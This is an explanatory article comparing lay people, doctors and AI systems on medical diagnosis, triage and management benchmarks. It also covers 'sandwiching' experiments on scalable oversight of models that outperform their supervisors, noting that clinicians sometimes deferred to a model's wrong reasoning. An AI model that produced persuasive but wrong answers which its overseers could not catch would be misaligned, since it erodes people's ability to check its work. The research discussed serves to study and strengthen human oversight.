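# How AI assistance changes the performance of non-experts and experts on medical knowledge and clinical reasoning

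## Who is compared, on what, and why

Research on AI assistance in medicine measures how well people answer questions about patients with and without help from an AI system. The system is now usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Some studies test non-experts, who lack the training the task calls for and are usually members of the public. Others test domain experts, who trained in the relevant field and practise in it, and a few test both. Everyone works on the same patients, most often presented as vignettes (written descriptions that serve as test cases). The researchers mark the responses against the study's answer key, and they often give the same vignettes to the chatbot on its own as well.

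### One headache and five scores

One vignette in the randomised trial reported in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Most headaches after a night out come from drink, lack of sleep or migraine, and they pass, but one that reaches its worst within seconds may be a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed into the space around the brain that can kill if it isn't treated quickly. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a set of ten invented cases for testing chatbots on stroke care, treats sending home a patient with this kind of sudden headache as a critical mistake and awards no points for the phase of the case in which it happens. The set also includes a woman in her twenties whose headache isn't caused by another disease. Part of that test is to avoid excessive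 investigation, so a rule such as "always call an ambulance" would fail too.

If the student has no help, his one advantage over everyone else is that he was there when the pain began. But he probably doesn't know that the speed of onset matters more than almost anything else he could report, so he may well assume the beer caused it and go to bed.

A chatbot gives a non-expert access to far more medical knowledge than he could learn, but its only information about his case is what he types. If he describes a bad headache after drinking, it may suggest water and painkillers. If he adds that the headache came on within a second, it is more likely to tell him to get help at once. He then has to decide whether to believe the advice, with little to judge it by except how sensible it sounds.

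A doctor would ask about the onset without prompting, and then about fainting, vomiting and a stiff neck, because a doctor knows which diagnoses each answer makes more or less likely. But doctors can also be hasty or tired, or be swayed by recent cases, such as a run of students with hangovers. A chatbot can give the doctor a second opinion to help with these weaknesses. The doctor is better able than the student to spot a silly suggestion, but may also dismiss a good one.

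Testing the chatbot alone is slightly artificial. Researchers give it the whole vignette and the question directly, so someone has already noticed and written down important details, such as the sudden onset of a symptom. Its score therefore measures how well it handles a well-prepared case, not how well it would handle a student's first message, which might omit those details.

Averaging the marks over many vignettes and many people gives five scores: non-experts without AI ("unassisted"), non-experts with AI ("assisted"), unassisted experts, assisted experts, and AI alone. Almost everything of interest is a difference between two of these scores.

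| Scores to compare | Question that the pair answers |
| --- | --- |
| Unassisted and assisted non-experts | Does the AI help lay people? (The difference is their uplift.) |
| Unassisted and assisted experts | Does it help doctors, and by how much? |
| Unassisted non-experts and unassisted experts | Does the task call for medical training at all? |
| AI alone and unassisted non-experts | Does the model have anything to offer a lay user? |
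| AI alone and unassisted experts | Does the model outscore a doctor who works without it? |
| AI alone and assisted non-experts | How much of the model's ability reaches a lay user? |
| AI alone and assisted experts | Does the doctor improve on the model's answer or spoil it? |
| Assisted non-experts and unassisted experts | Could a lay person with a chatbot match a doctor on this task? |
| Assisted non-experts and assisted experts | Does training still matter once everybody has the tool? |

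The one remaining comparison, unassisted non-experts against assisted experts, cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of the tool. The four rows of the table that use a score for AI alone do not measure uplift, so a high score there does not prove that chatbots help patients, although it is often taken as proof.

"Unassisted" also rarely means without any resources. The control group in the Oxford trial could search online or rely on their own judgement, so the trial measured what a chatbot adds to what people already do. Comparing chatbot users with people who may not look anything up would be an easier test, and would probably make the chatbot seem more helpful.

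### What clinical reasoning involves

The skill being tested is called clinical reasoning. Gruppen (2016), in *Clinical Reasoning*, acknowledges that the term has no generally accepted definition and that many articles on the subject don't try to define it. His working description is a cycle in which the physician combines what she knows with the first facts about the patient to form a picture of the problem, uses that picture to decide what to find out next, and then revises it. She repeats this until she is confident enough to name a disease or act. The medical teachers quoted in *Teaching clinical reasoning in medical education* describe it more simply as collecting and interpreting information about a patient to reach a list of possible diagnoses and a plan.

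Clinical reasoning starts with gathering information and returns to it repeatedly. In the student's case, the key question is how fast the pain came on, and someone who doesn't ask it may never make up for the omission. Many vignettes include all the important facts and leave out the rest, so participants only have to interpret what they are given.

A reasoner uses the facts to form a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The student's might include a hangover, migraine, meningitis and a subarachnoid haemorrhage. The most likely condition is often not the most dangerous one, and a good reasoner considers both.

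The next step is to choose a disposition, the level of care, which ranges from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The right disposition doesn't always depend on the right diagnosis. A student with a brain bleed might mistake it for meningitis but still correctly call an ambulance. Another might consider a bleed, decide it is too unlikely to act on, and go to bed. It is therefore useful for studies of lay people to score diagnosis and disposition separately.

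Management covers the decisions that follow diagnosis, about tests, treatment and follow-up. Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022), in *Management reasoning scripts*, treat it as a distinct kind of reasoning because it has to consider the patient's preferences, circumstances and limited resources as well as the medical facts. It is also much harder to mark than diagnosis. Gruppen points out that a diagnosis is right or wrong, while a treatment often proves right or wrong only in hindsight, and two doctors can argue plausibly for quite different plans. He thinks this partly explains why researchers have studied diagnosis so much more.

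Clinical reasoning differs from recalling medical facts. An exam question that asks which condition causes a headache that peaks within seconds tests recall, because the clue is in the question, whereas the student's case tests whether anyone looks for that clue. *Diagnosing virtual patients* distinguishes "knowing what", which is knowledge of facts and concepts, from "knowing how", which is knowledge of the possible routes to a diagnosis. It then divides diagnosis into activities such as forming hypotheses, producing evidence and evaluating it.

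Clinical reasoning is not fully separate from medical knowledge, though. According to Gruppen, the most reproducible result in decades of research is that clinical reasoning depends heavily on content. How well someone solves a problem in one branch of medicine is a poor predictor of how well they will do in another, because performance depends on knowledge of the subject rather than a general talent for reasoning. This gives some reason to hope that chatbots can help, since they have extensive knowledge. It also means that a few vignettes cannot establish how skilled anyone is overall.

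Under the definition used here, whether a doctor is an expert depends on the question. A family doctor is an expert on most headaches but may be a non-expert on a question for a kidney specialist. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *First, do NOHARM*. They took 100 cases, across ten specialties, from physicians' written requests for specialist advice and had specialists rate the possible actions in each case. They then asked 101 generalist physicians, all fully qualified but non-experts on much of what the cases covered, to write management plans. Each physician handled six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chatbot the researchers provided, and two with any tool the physician liked. The researchers also ran AI systems alone on the same cases.

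### Whether AI improves health decisions

Most of these studies test whether AI leads to better health decisions, and many people already use it for health purposes. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms (diagnosis), and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor (disposition). Use is more common among adults under 30 (44%) than among those 65 and over (17%).

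The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024. It also found that 56% of all adults, and 69% of the monthly users, were confident that they could tell true from false in what a chatbot tells them about health, though a poll cannot show whether they are right.

*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (KFF, 2026) reports that about one in five people who used AI for health gave trouble affording or reaching care as a major reason. Without the chatbot, these people may get no advice at all, so the relevant comparison for them is between lay people with the tool and lay people without it, rather than between the chatbot and a doctor.

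The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) puts doctors' "awareness or use" of AI of any kind at 81%. That figure combines the 72% who have at least one use of AI in their practice with the 9% who are unsure which uses their practice offers. Many of the uses are clerical, such as billing codes and visit notes. The uses closer to clinical reasoning are summaries of research and standards of care, which 39% of doctors use (up from 13% in 2024), and help with diagnosis, which 17% use. None of these figures is specific to chatbots. Wu and colleagues write that 66% of American physicians use language models, but this is probably too high for 2024, because the Association reports the same percentage that year for awareness or use of any AI.

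The survey also suggests that doctors often do not know when a patient has already consulted a chatbot. Of the doctors who answered, 30% believed most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them about it.

Wu and colleagues observe that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, although the models cannot reliably indicate when an output is uncertain. A lay person using a model at home has no such reviewer. Wu and colleagues add that as a model becomes more accurate, the risk grows that reviewers will miss its remaining errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

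### Whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do

Some researchers use medicine mainly as a convenient test case. They study how to supervise a model reliably even after it outperforms its supervisors at the task, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls scalable oversight. This is hard to study directly because if a model outperforms everyone, nobody can tell whether the supervision worked.

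In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way round this, with medical advice as the opening example. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could plausibly give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But it had been trained to continue text, so by default it produced what a random internet user might have written. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had got it.

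The proposed experiment is called sandwiching because it places the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. The aim is to find a method that lets the less capable group reach the judgements of the more capable one. Cotra's sketches of such experiments dealt with computer code, questions in economics or physics, and translation. Bowman and colleagues applied the design to the medical example. In their version, non-clinicians try to prompt or train a language model to give only appropriate advice, without involving a clinician or consulting the medical literature.

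The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack some crucial knowledge or skill. They have to get reliable work out of the model and develop justified confidence that it is reliable. The model has most or all of the knowledge the task needs but does not apply it dependably, so it scores well below the experts on a plain test. The experts take no part until the end, when they judge how far the non-experts succeeded.

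The design depends on keeping the experts out while the non-experts work. If the non-experts could consult a doctor, the experiment would show only that doctors are useful, and no doctor will be able to fill that role for a model that surpasses everyone. Leaving the experts out altogether would be worse, because the non-experts would then judge their own answers, and a method that produced persuasive but wrong answers would pass. After the experts give their verdict, the researchers can revise the method and start another round. They hope to develop a method that works on new tasks at the first attempt, without an expert verdict to correct it.

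Bowman and colleagues allow two simplifications, both of which they used in a small trial on exam questions and reading comprehension. Participants can only converse with the model, not retrain it, and an existing answer key can stand in for the experts. Under those terms, a study in which lay people use a chatbot and are scored against a key written by doctors is close to a sandwiching experiment. Two conditions still need checking. The first is that AI alone scores between unassisted non-experts and unassisted experts. Wu and colleagues note that language models have already outscored people on some tests of diagnosis and management. On such tasks, the expert standard has to come from specialists or from a key that several experts agree on together. The second condition is justified confidence, which a study misses if it records only whether the final answer was correct.

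In an early online discussion of sandwiching, one defence of the proposal was that few people had yet worked on the problem, so nobody could say how hard it was. A sceptic answered that very similar problems are centuries old and still have no good solution. For example, a business owner who knows no law can hire a lawyer who does not know the business, but the contract they write together will usually be worse than one written by an owner who is also a lawyer. The student with the headache is in much the same position. He knows what happened to him and the chatbot has the medical knowledge, so the quality of the advice is limited by the information they exchange.

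## Choosing a medical task with a real gap between non-experts and experts

How much a chatbot can help also depends on the task. If lay people already answer most of the questions correctly, a chatbot can add little. If doctors do badly too, a lay person who catches up with them hasn't gained much. To measure how far AI moves lay people towards doctors' performance, researchers need a task that doctors do clearly better than lay people when neither group has AI.

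### What a suitable task needs

Unassisted non-experts should do poorly on the task, and researchers have to measure this because intuitions about what lay people know are unreliable. They also have to allow for guessing on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a person who knows nothing averages 25%, so a lay score of 40% reflects less knowledge than it appears to. A score near zero can also be misleading, because it may only mean that lay people couldn't understand the abbreviations in the vignette. In that case, a chatbot that only explains the abbreviations will seem to be good at diagnosis.

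Experts should do well on the task and agree with each other. A low expert score may mean that the cases are too hard, that the doctors come from the wrong specialty or that the answer key is wrong. The score alone doesn't show which, but how much the doctors agree can help narrow it down. If nine doctors out of ten give one answer and the key has another, the key is the first thing to check. If the ten give ten different answers, the case description probably leaves out something a doctor would need.

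The researchers also need a way to establish the right answer. A biopsy, a blood culture or a surgeon's findings can confirm a diagnosis, so the researchers can grade an answer even if none of the participating doctors could have given it. No laboratory test shows how urgently a patient needed care, so a panel usually has to judge which disposition was right.

Nearly everyone has a search engine at home, so a quick search shouldn't reveal the answer to the task. Published teaching cases are risky because searching for a few unusual symptoms can bring up the original article. Banning searches solves that problem but leaves the control group with less help than real patients and doctors have. Researchers can avoid both problems by writing new cases, then searching for the key phrases themselves to check whether the answer comes up.

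The last thing to establish is how well the AI performs alone on the same items, using the model version that participants will use. An older model's score on similar questions is not enough, because within a few years models have gone from performing worse than doctors to performing better on several of the tasks described here.

### Where non-experts fall short

Licensing-exam questions are the easiest task to run. Each is a multiple-choice question about a patient described in a paragraph. Lay people do badly mainly because they lack facts, such as the name of an enzyme or the side effects of a drug. Models can now supply those facts. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports a score of 100% on MedQA, a standard set of such questions. A participant with a model like that only needs to paste in the question, so the assisted score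 mostly measures whether people do this and believe the reply.

In self-triage tasks, people choose what care to seek and how soon, usually from a short description of symptoms. They typically go wrong by misjudging urgency. In *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of the GPT-3 artificial intelligence model*, Levine, Tuwani and colleagues (2024) compared lay people, practising doctors and GPT-3 on the same 48 short vignettes. The 5,000 lay participants, all from the United States, could search the internet. They chose the correct level of urgency from four options 74% of the time, compared with 91% for the doctors and about 70% for GPT-3. On diagnosis, the lay people scored 54%, the doctors 96% and GPT-3 88%.

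GPT-3 is obsolete, but the human scores are still useful. Doctors outscored lay people by 42 percentage points at naming the illness, but by only 17 at deciding what to do about it. Most people already know that colds pass and that crushing chest pain needs immediate care. The decision about care matters more to the patient than the name of the disease, but it leaves a chatbot less room to help. A study of these decisions needs cases in which ordinary instinct fails, like the student's sudden headache, and some harmless ones that look alarming.

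In a full case, the reader gets the history, examination and test results and has to give a diagnosis. A lay reader could look up every term and still misjudge how likely each diagnosis is. Suppose a rare disease affects 1 person in 100,000 and always causes a certain rash, while a common disease affects 1 in 100 and causes the rash in a tenth of the people who have it. The common disease produces the rash in 1 person in 1,000, so it is 100 times more likely to be the explanation, even though the rare one fits the textbook description better. Doctors learn these frequencies as much from years of seeing patients as from books.

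In the most demanding format, the participant reads a sentence or two about the patient and has to ask for everything else. Non-experts don't know which symptoms matter, so they fail to ask things like how fast the student's headache came on.

When managing a patient's condition, non-experts lack facts about drugs and guidelines, and they also have to weigh a likely benefit against an unlikely harm. A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee good management. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, tested eight doctors in Poland and five AI systems on 150 invented primary-care consultations, in which each had to question a simulated patient. Four of the systems were general-purpose models, and the fifth was Doctorina, made by the company most of the researchers belong to. In all six groups (the doctors and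 each AI system), naming the right disease correlated only weakly with the quality of the treatment plan (0.09 to 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Doctorina named the right disease in 23 cases where its plan fell short in some respect, and the wrong disease in 14 cases where its plan was good throughout.

Reviewers scored the doctors' plans at 67 out of 100 for tests and 61 for treatment, below all five AI systems. The weakest of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 72 and 63. *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者* (冯, 2026) describes a comparison of AMIE, Google's system for conversations with patients, with 21 general practitioners (GPs) on more than 100 simulated visits. AMIE matched the GPs on management reasoning overall, but its tests and treatments were more precise and it followed guidelines better.

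Reading images is a different kind of task because non-experts haven't trained their perception. A radiologist notices a faint shadow behind the heart that a lay person looks straight at and misses. The lay person can't describe to a chatbot what they haven't seen, so they have to upload the picture, and then they can hardly check the reply. Images are therefore a hard test of whether non-experts can supervise an AI, but a poor test of how well people and chatbots exchange information. High scores on written cases don't show how well a model reads scans, so researchers have to measure that separately.

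### Microsoft's sequential-diagnosis benchmark

SDBench (Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark) is the most detailed test of diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests. Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, told Reuters that AI now passes multiple-choice tests every time, but that no patient had ever come to him with a neat summary (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). Nori, Daswani and colleagues built this harder test from 304 teaching cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published since 2017 (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025).

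A participant, human or machine, starts with a few lines about a patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, and antibiotics haven't helped. The participant can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases a finding only when the participant asks for it. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work", so the participant has to name the test. It doesn't interpret results or give hints. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case and doesn't mark it as invented. It does this because participants in early trials could tell from the reply "not available" that they were on the wrong track. Doctors who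 reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems, but decided that none of them had given away the diagnosis.

Another language model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, meaning the patient's care would be much the same as under the published diagnosis. The researchers also add up the costs, using $300 for each visit and an American health system's price for each test, so ordering more tests raises a participant's total.

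Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, is a set of instructions that makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, another picks the tests that would best tell them apart, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks for inconsistencies. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model treated an antibiotic as the suspected cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, using the same model, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, and a test confirmed this, at a total cost of $795.

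For the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. Because the original articles are online, the doctors could not use outside resources such as search engines or language models. They got 19.9% of the diagnoses right on the 56 most recent cases, and the best of them reached 41%. On all 304 cases, o3 alone scored 78.6%. MAI-DxO raised that to 81.9%, a gain that could be due to chance, and to 85.5% when several panels ran in parallel.

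Memorised articles probably don't explain the difference. Most of the 56 recent cases appeared in journals after the models' training data ended, and the AI systems did slightly better on those cases than on the rest. The ban on references is a bigger problem, since few doctors would try to diagnose a puzzling case without looking anything up.

The next results came out in *Science* on 22 October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This time, one comparison allowed doctors to use textbooks and the internet. On the 304 hard cases, MAI-DxO scored 83%, doctors with references 36% and doctors without them 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). References cut MAI-DxO's lead from 61 points to 47. If any of the doctors found the original articles, that would have narrowed the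 lead further.

The 2026 study added a set of more typical emergency department cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. These cases come from de-identified hospital records, and Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe them on the benchmark's public page, *SDBench*, as closer in form to discharge summaries.

Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases alone and 83.2% with the MAI-DxO panel, and Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that the panel's contribution is limited on emergency cases. The panel had a larger effect on spending, which 字母榜 puts at $8,409 per case for GPT-5 alone, $5,430 with the panel, and $4,725 for doctors with references. Spending was lowest for a version with a budget, at $2,241 per case with 80.9% accuracy.

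The doctors were all generalists working alone. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, and neither took part. We can therefore learn a good deal from the result about a family doctor without colleagues, but not much about a large teaching hospital.

SDBench would also be a poor choice for measuring how much AI narrows the gap between lay people and general doctors. Doctors with references score 36 points on the hard cases, so the gap there can't be more than 36 points. Part of it would reflect vocabulary, since lay people can't order a test if they don't know what it's called. The hard cases suit a study that treats generalists as the non-experts and specialists as the experts, provided someone first measures how well specialists do on them.

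### How the order of the groups has changed

In the GPT-3 study, the model did better than lay people but worse than doctors on diagnosis, as a sandwiching experiment requires. On judging urgency, it did no better than lay people. In the newer studies, AI did better than the doctors tested, including on tasks where it had to gather the information itself. However, Nkansah and colleagues cite earlier work in which general-purpose models did worse than doctors on cases from real records, and worse still when they had to request the facts step by step.

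| Task | Lay people | Doctors | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis, short vignettes (Levine and colleagues) | 54% | 96% | 88% |
| Disposition, same vignettes | 74% | 91% | about 70% |
| Hard interactive cases, 2025 (Nori and colleagues) | not tested | 20% | 79% to 86% |
| Hard interactive cases, 2026 (EconoTimes) | not tested | 36% with references, 22% without | 83% |
| Typical emergency cases, 2026 (EconoTimes) | not tested | 47% | 80% |
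| Emergency cases, MIRA (冯) | not tested | 78% | 88% |
| Primary-care consultations (Nkansah and colleagues) | not tested | 57% | 67% to 82% |

MIRA, a model from Heidelberg University Hospital, questions a simulated patient and can choose from more than 85,000 tests and treatments. The six doctors compared with MIRA came from several specialties and scored 78% on emergency cases, while the generalists in Microsoft's study scored 47% on its cases. The two studies used different cases and different kinds of doctor, so a doctor's score from one can't be used as the expert level in the other.

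The wording of the question can even reverse the ranking of doctors and models. When Nkansah and colleagues counted only the single designated diagnosis as correct, the doctors scored lowest, at 57%. When they also accepted the other conditions on the reference list, the doctors rose to 85%, ahead of GPT-5.6-sol (82%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (79%). The doctors often chose a reasonable diagnosis other than the one the case's author had in mind. Their lead over the two models is small, though, and reviewers judged the doctors and the general-purpose models in separate sessions.

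Doctors keep a clearer advantage in work that these simulations do for the participant, such as pressing the abdomen, listening to the chest, noticing that the patient looks grey and putting the findings into clinical language. Specialists may also still outperform AI in their own fields. Nkansah and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 83 studies in which generative AI did about as well as doctors overall but worse than expert doctors. That average covers many models and tasks, and the analysts judged 76% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, so it can't show how a current model compares with a specialist.

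It is also unclear how well AI systems recognise that nothing is seriously wrong. Family doctors spend much of the week seeing patients who are healthy or have harmless complaints, but the hard cases in SDBench include no such patients, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a system finds disease that isn't there.

### Sandwiching when the model is ahead of the experts

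The original sandwiching design assumed that experts could judge the non-experts' work at the end. A generalist who scores 36% can't judge answers from a system that scores 83%. Researchers can use a weaker model so that experts outscore it again. This is cheap and makes the answers easy to mark, but weaker models make more mistakes and cruder ones, and people who learn to catch those may miss a strong model's rarer errors.

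Another way to get a gap is to use more qualified people in both groups, with generalist doctors as the non-experts and specialists as the experts. Wu and colleagues in effect did this when they tested generalists on questions meant for specialists. Generalists are realistic supervisors because they would use such a system at work, and specialists can still determine the correct answer. Even this approach stops working once a model outperforms the specialists.

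To study supervision of a model that is better than every available doctor, researchers need answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as biopsy results. Such studies are easier to do for diagnosis than for management or urgency.

The choice of score also matters more, because a total score can't distinguish supervision from deference, which means adopting the AI's answer without an independent reason to think it right. Suppose a non-expert works through 100 cases with a model that gets 83 right. If she copies every answer, she scores 83. She also scores 83 if she checks each answer, corrects six of the model's 17 errors and wrongly overrules six of its right answers. Researchers have to count separately how often people reject the model's wrong answers and its right ones, and they need enough wrong answers in the set to make the count meaningful.

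Some of those errors may be impossible for any supervisor in the study to catch. In the Polish consultations, all five AI systems named the designated disease in 70 of the 150 cases, and all five missed it in eight. In seven of those eight, every doctor who had the case missed it too, though the answer key may be wrong in those seven. Comparing models looks more promising, because at least one of the other four systems was right in 19 of the 27 cases that Doctorina got wrong. But in 72 cases some systems named the disease and others missed it, so a non-expert who investigated every such disagreement would have had to check nearly half the set.

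## Writing the cases and settling the correct answers

Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the seven Polish consultations that no doctor or AI system got right were very hard or had the wrong answer in the key. To find out, they would need to know where the researchers got each case, what they changed, who decided on the correct answer and what information those people had when they decided.

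### Finding and rewriting cases

Exam questions are the easiest source to use because they come with answers. But they are often on the internet, and their authors have usually removed the irrelevant detail that a doctor has to sift through at work. Patient records keep that detail, but they raise privacy problems and rarely contain an answer that researchers can use for marking. New cases, such as the ones doctors wrote for the Oxford trial, avoid the privacy problem and are not yet online. However, the author already knows the diagnosis and may include only the facts that point to it.

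Wu and colleagues drew the cases for their benchmark, NOHARM, from 4,356 requests for advice at Stanford Health Care, which specialists had answered from the patient's file. Three physicians read a random sample and picked 149 candidates that were detailed and important enough. They changed ages, laboratory values, drug lists and other incidental details so that nobody could trace a case to a patient. Specialists then reviewed each case, and it went into the benchmark only if all its reviewers approved both the case and the recommended answer. In 61% of cases they made small changes first, such as supplying a missing fact or adding an acceptable alternative treatment. That left 100 cases, ten per specialty.

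A case with a missing fact can't be marked fairly, but adding the fact makes the case easier than the question the doctor originally sent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their additions may have raised the scores of both people and models. They also chose cases for their clinical importance, so the rate of harmful errors on NOHARM does not estimate the rate in ordinary practice.

A vignette's wording can reveal the answer. Doctors call a headache like the student's a "thunderclap headache", and anyone who searches for that phrase online will soon read about bleeding around the brain. A vignette for lay people should describe the pain as the student would, perhaps as "the worst headache of my life, and it came on in a second".

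Researchers can also test whether the answers depend on details that shouldn't matter. For each NOHARM case, specialists chose ten alterations, such as an extra item in the medical history, that left the correct advice unchanged. All the models did worse across the altered versions. However, Wu and colleagues plot each model's worst score on any version, which can't rise as they add versions, so the comparison between models is more informative than the fall itself. Scores fell less for clinical systems that look up medical literature before answering than for general-purpose models.

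### Options, lists and free text

With multiple choice, participants only have to recognise the right answer. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve language models the same 2,576 exam questions with and without the answer options. The average score fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. Blind guessing explains part of the difference, since a model that knew 51% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 63%. The other 19 points must have other sources, such as ruling out implausible options or recognising the right one.

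Some of the loss probably comes from how the questions are worded, though. One asks for "the true statement" about a molar tooth, which has no single answer without the options. Researchers who want open answers therefore need to rewrite such questions as well as delete the options. High multiple-choice scores are also a poor guide to how well people do when they use a model. In the Oxford trial, MedQA scores did not predict users' results.

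A ranked list of diagnoses is a compromise between multiple choice and free text. If the student's doctor writes "migraine, subarachnoid haemorrhage, meningitis", she is marked wrong if only the top answer counts, but right if any of the first three counts. Researchers have to set that rule, and the maximum length of the list, before they see the answers. Otherwise a chatbot that lists ten diseases will beat a doctor who stops at three. Researchers also have to decide which near misses to accept, a choice that changed the ranking of doctors and models in the Polish study.

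Free-text answers are the closest to what doctors and patients produce, but they are the hardest to mark. Even multiple-choice answers can be marked wrongly. In *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes lost marks for correct answers because the answers were not in the required format. GPT-5.1, for example, occasionally wrote a paragraph when the instructions asked for a short answer. The researchers changed their marking program to accept the option's letter, its exact text, or both.

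### Selecting questions that a model gets wrong

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five sets of worked answers, with experts' notes on the errors, for use in studies of supervision. One set, Adversarial MedQA, has 319 five-option questions from the American exam benchmark MedQA. According to the key, a version of GPT-4 from early 2024 had answered 255 of them wrongly and 64 correctly, a score of 20%, which is what guessing would produce. The researchers checked that the answers didn't appear on the first page of a Google search.

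Two clinicians then answered each question. They could look things up and see GPT-4's answer and reasoning, but not the answer key. They spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet the clinician who answered all 319 matched the key on only 52%, and the nine who shared the role of second clinician each matched it on 51% to 59%. On 97 questions, neither clinician matched the key. Recchia and colleagues flagged these as unreliable and reported results for the remaining 222.

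The method of selection helps to explain this. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 questions in an exam have a wrong answer in the key, and that a model gives the truly correct answer to 90% of questions. It makes 95 mistakes on the 950 sound questions. On the 50 faulty ones, its correct answers are marked wrong, so nearly all of those count as mistakes too. Selecting the questions the model appears to get wrong therefore yields about 145, and about a third of them have a wrong key, compared with one in 20 in the whole exam.

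The figures for Adversarial MedQA fit this pattern. Only two of the 64 questions that GPT-4 had supposedly answered correctly turned out to be unreliable, compared with 95 of the 255 it had supposedly answered wrongly.

But the clinicians could see GPT-4's argument, which may also have led some of them to abandon the right answer. A change during the project provides a partial test. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues warned the clinicians that the model did badly on the set. The first clinician's agreement with GPT-4 then fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians' answers hardly changed. So at least one expert had probably been deferring to the model, unless the later questions happened to be easier. It would have been safer to collect the experts' own answers before showing them GPT-4's.

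Selecting questions for GPT-4's mistakes also distorts the comparison between models and people. The selection fixed GPT-4's score at 20% in advance, so that score doesn't measure its medical knowledge. A different model will probably score higher even if it is no better, because the questions weren't selected for its mistakes.

Expert performance can also set too low a ceiling. Recchia and colleagues asked additional clinicians to judge whether GPT-4's answers to the 222 reliable questions were correct. The clinicians judged correctly 58% of the time, compared with 84% for OpenAI's o3-mini model. Because 160 of the 222 answers were wrong, rejecting every answer unread would have scored 72%. The clinicians accepted 92% of the correct answers but rejected only 44% of the wrong ones. If a sandwiching experiment used these clinicians as its expert standard, non-experts could meet that standard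 and still score below 72%.

Calling a question reliable when at least one of two clinicians matches the key is also a weak safeguard. Two people guessing at random from five options would produce at least one match on 36% of questions. The rule discards hard questions with correct keys, which are needed to test supervision.

Most of the clinicians worked in Britain, but the questions were based on American practice, which differs on many points that are often tested in exams. For example, the American task force on preventive care recommends a mammogram every two years from the age of 40, while the British programme invites women every three years from about 50. A British doctor can therefore get a question wrong by following the correct guideline for her own patients. Recchia and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the mismatches, but they can't distinguish it from faulty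 answer keys and honest mistakes using their data. One doctor in the pool had passed all the American licensing exams and matched the key 57% of the time, no better than the best of the others, but on only 35 questions. Researchers can avoid the problem by naming the country in the question and recruiting doctors who practise there.

### Marking where an argument goes wrong

People can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. If the student ignores a chatbot's advice to sleep off his headache because the reply has a spelling mistake, he is right by luck, and he will accept the same advice when it is spelled correctly. Researchers can tell whether someone understood why an answer was wrong only if they know where the error is.

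The surgical part of FindTheFlaws has 55 two-option questions adapted from a surgery textbook. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote one argument for each option, which gave 220 arguments, half of them for the wrong option. A surgical resident and a British general practitioner reviewed every sentence and noted any that seemed untrue, illogical or misleading. Both objected to 598 of the 2,383 sentences, and neither objected to 1,306. Only one objected to each of the remaining 479, which Recchia and colleagues labelled ambiguous and left out of the scoring.

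The two reviewers agreed on 79.9% of the sentences. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

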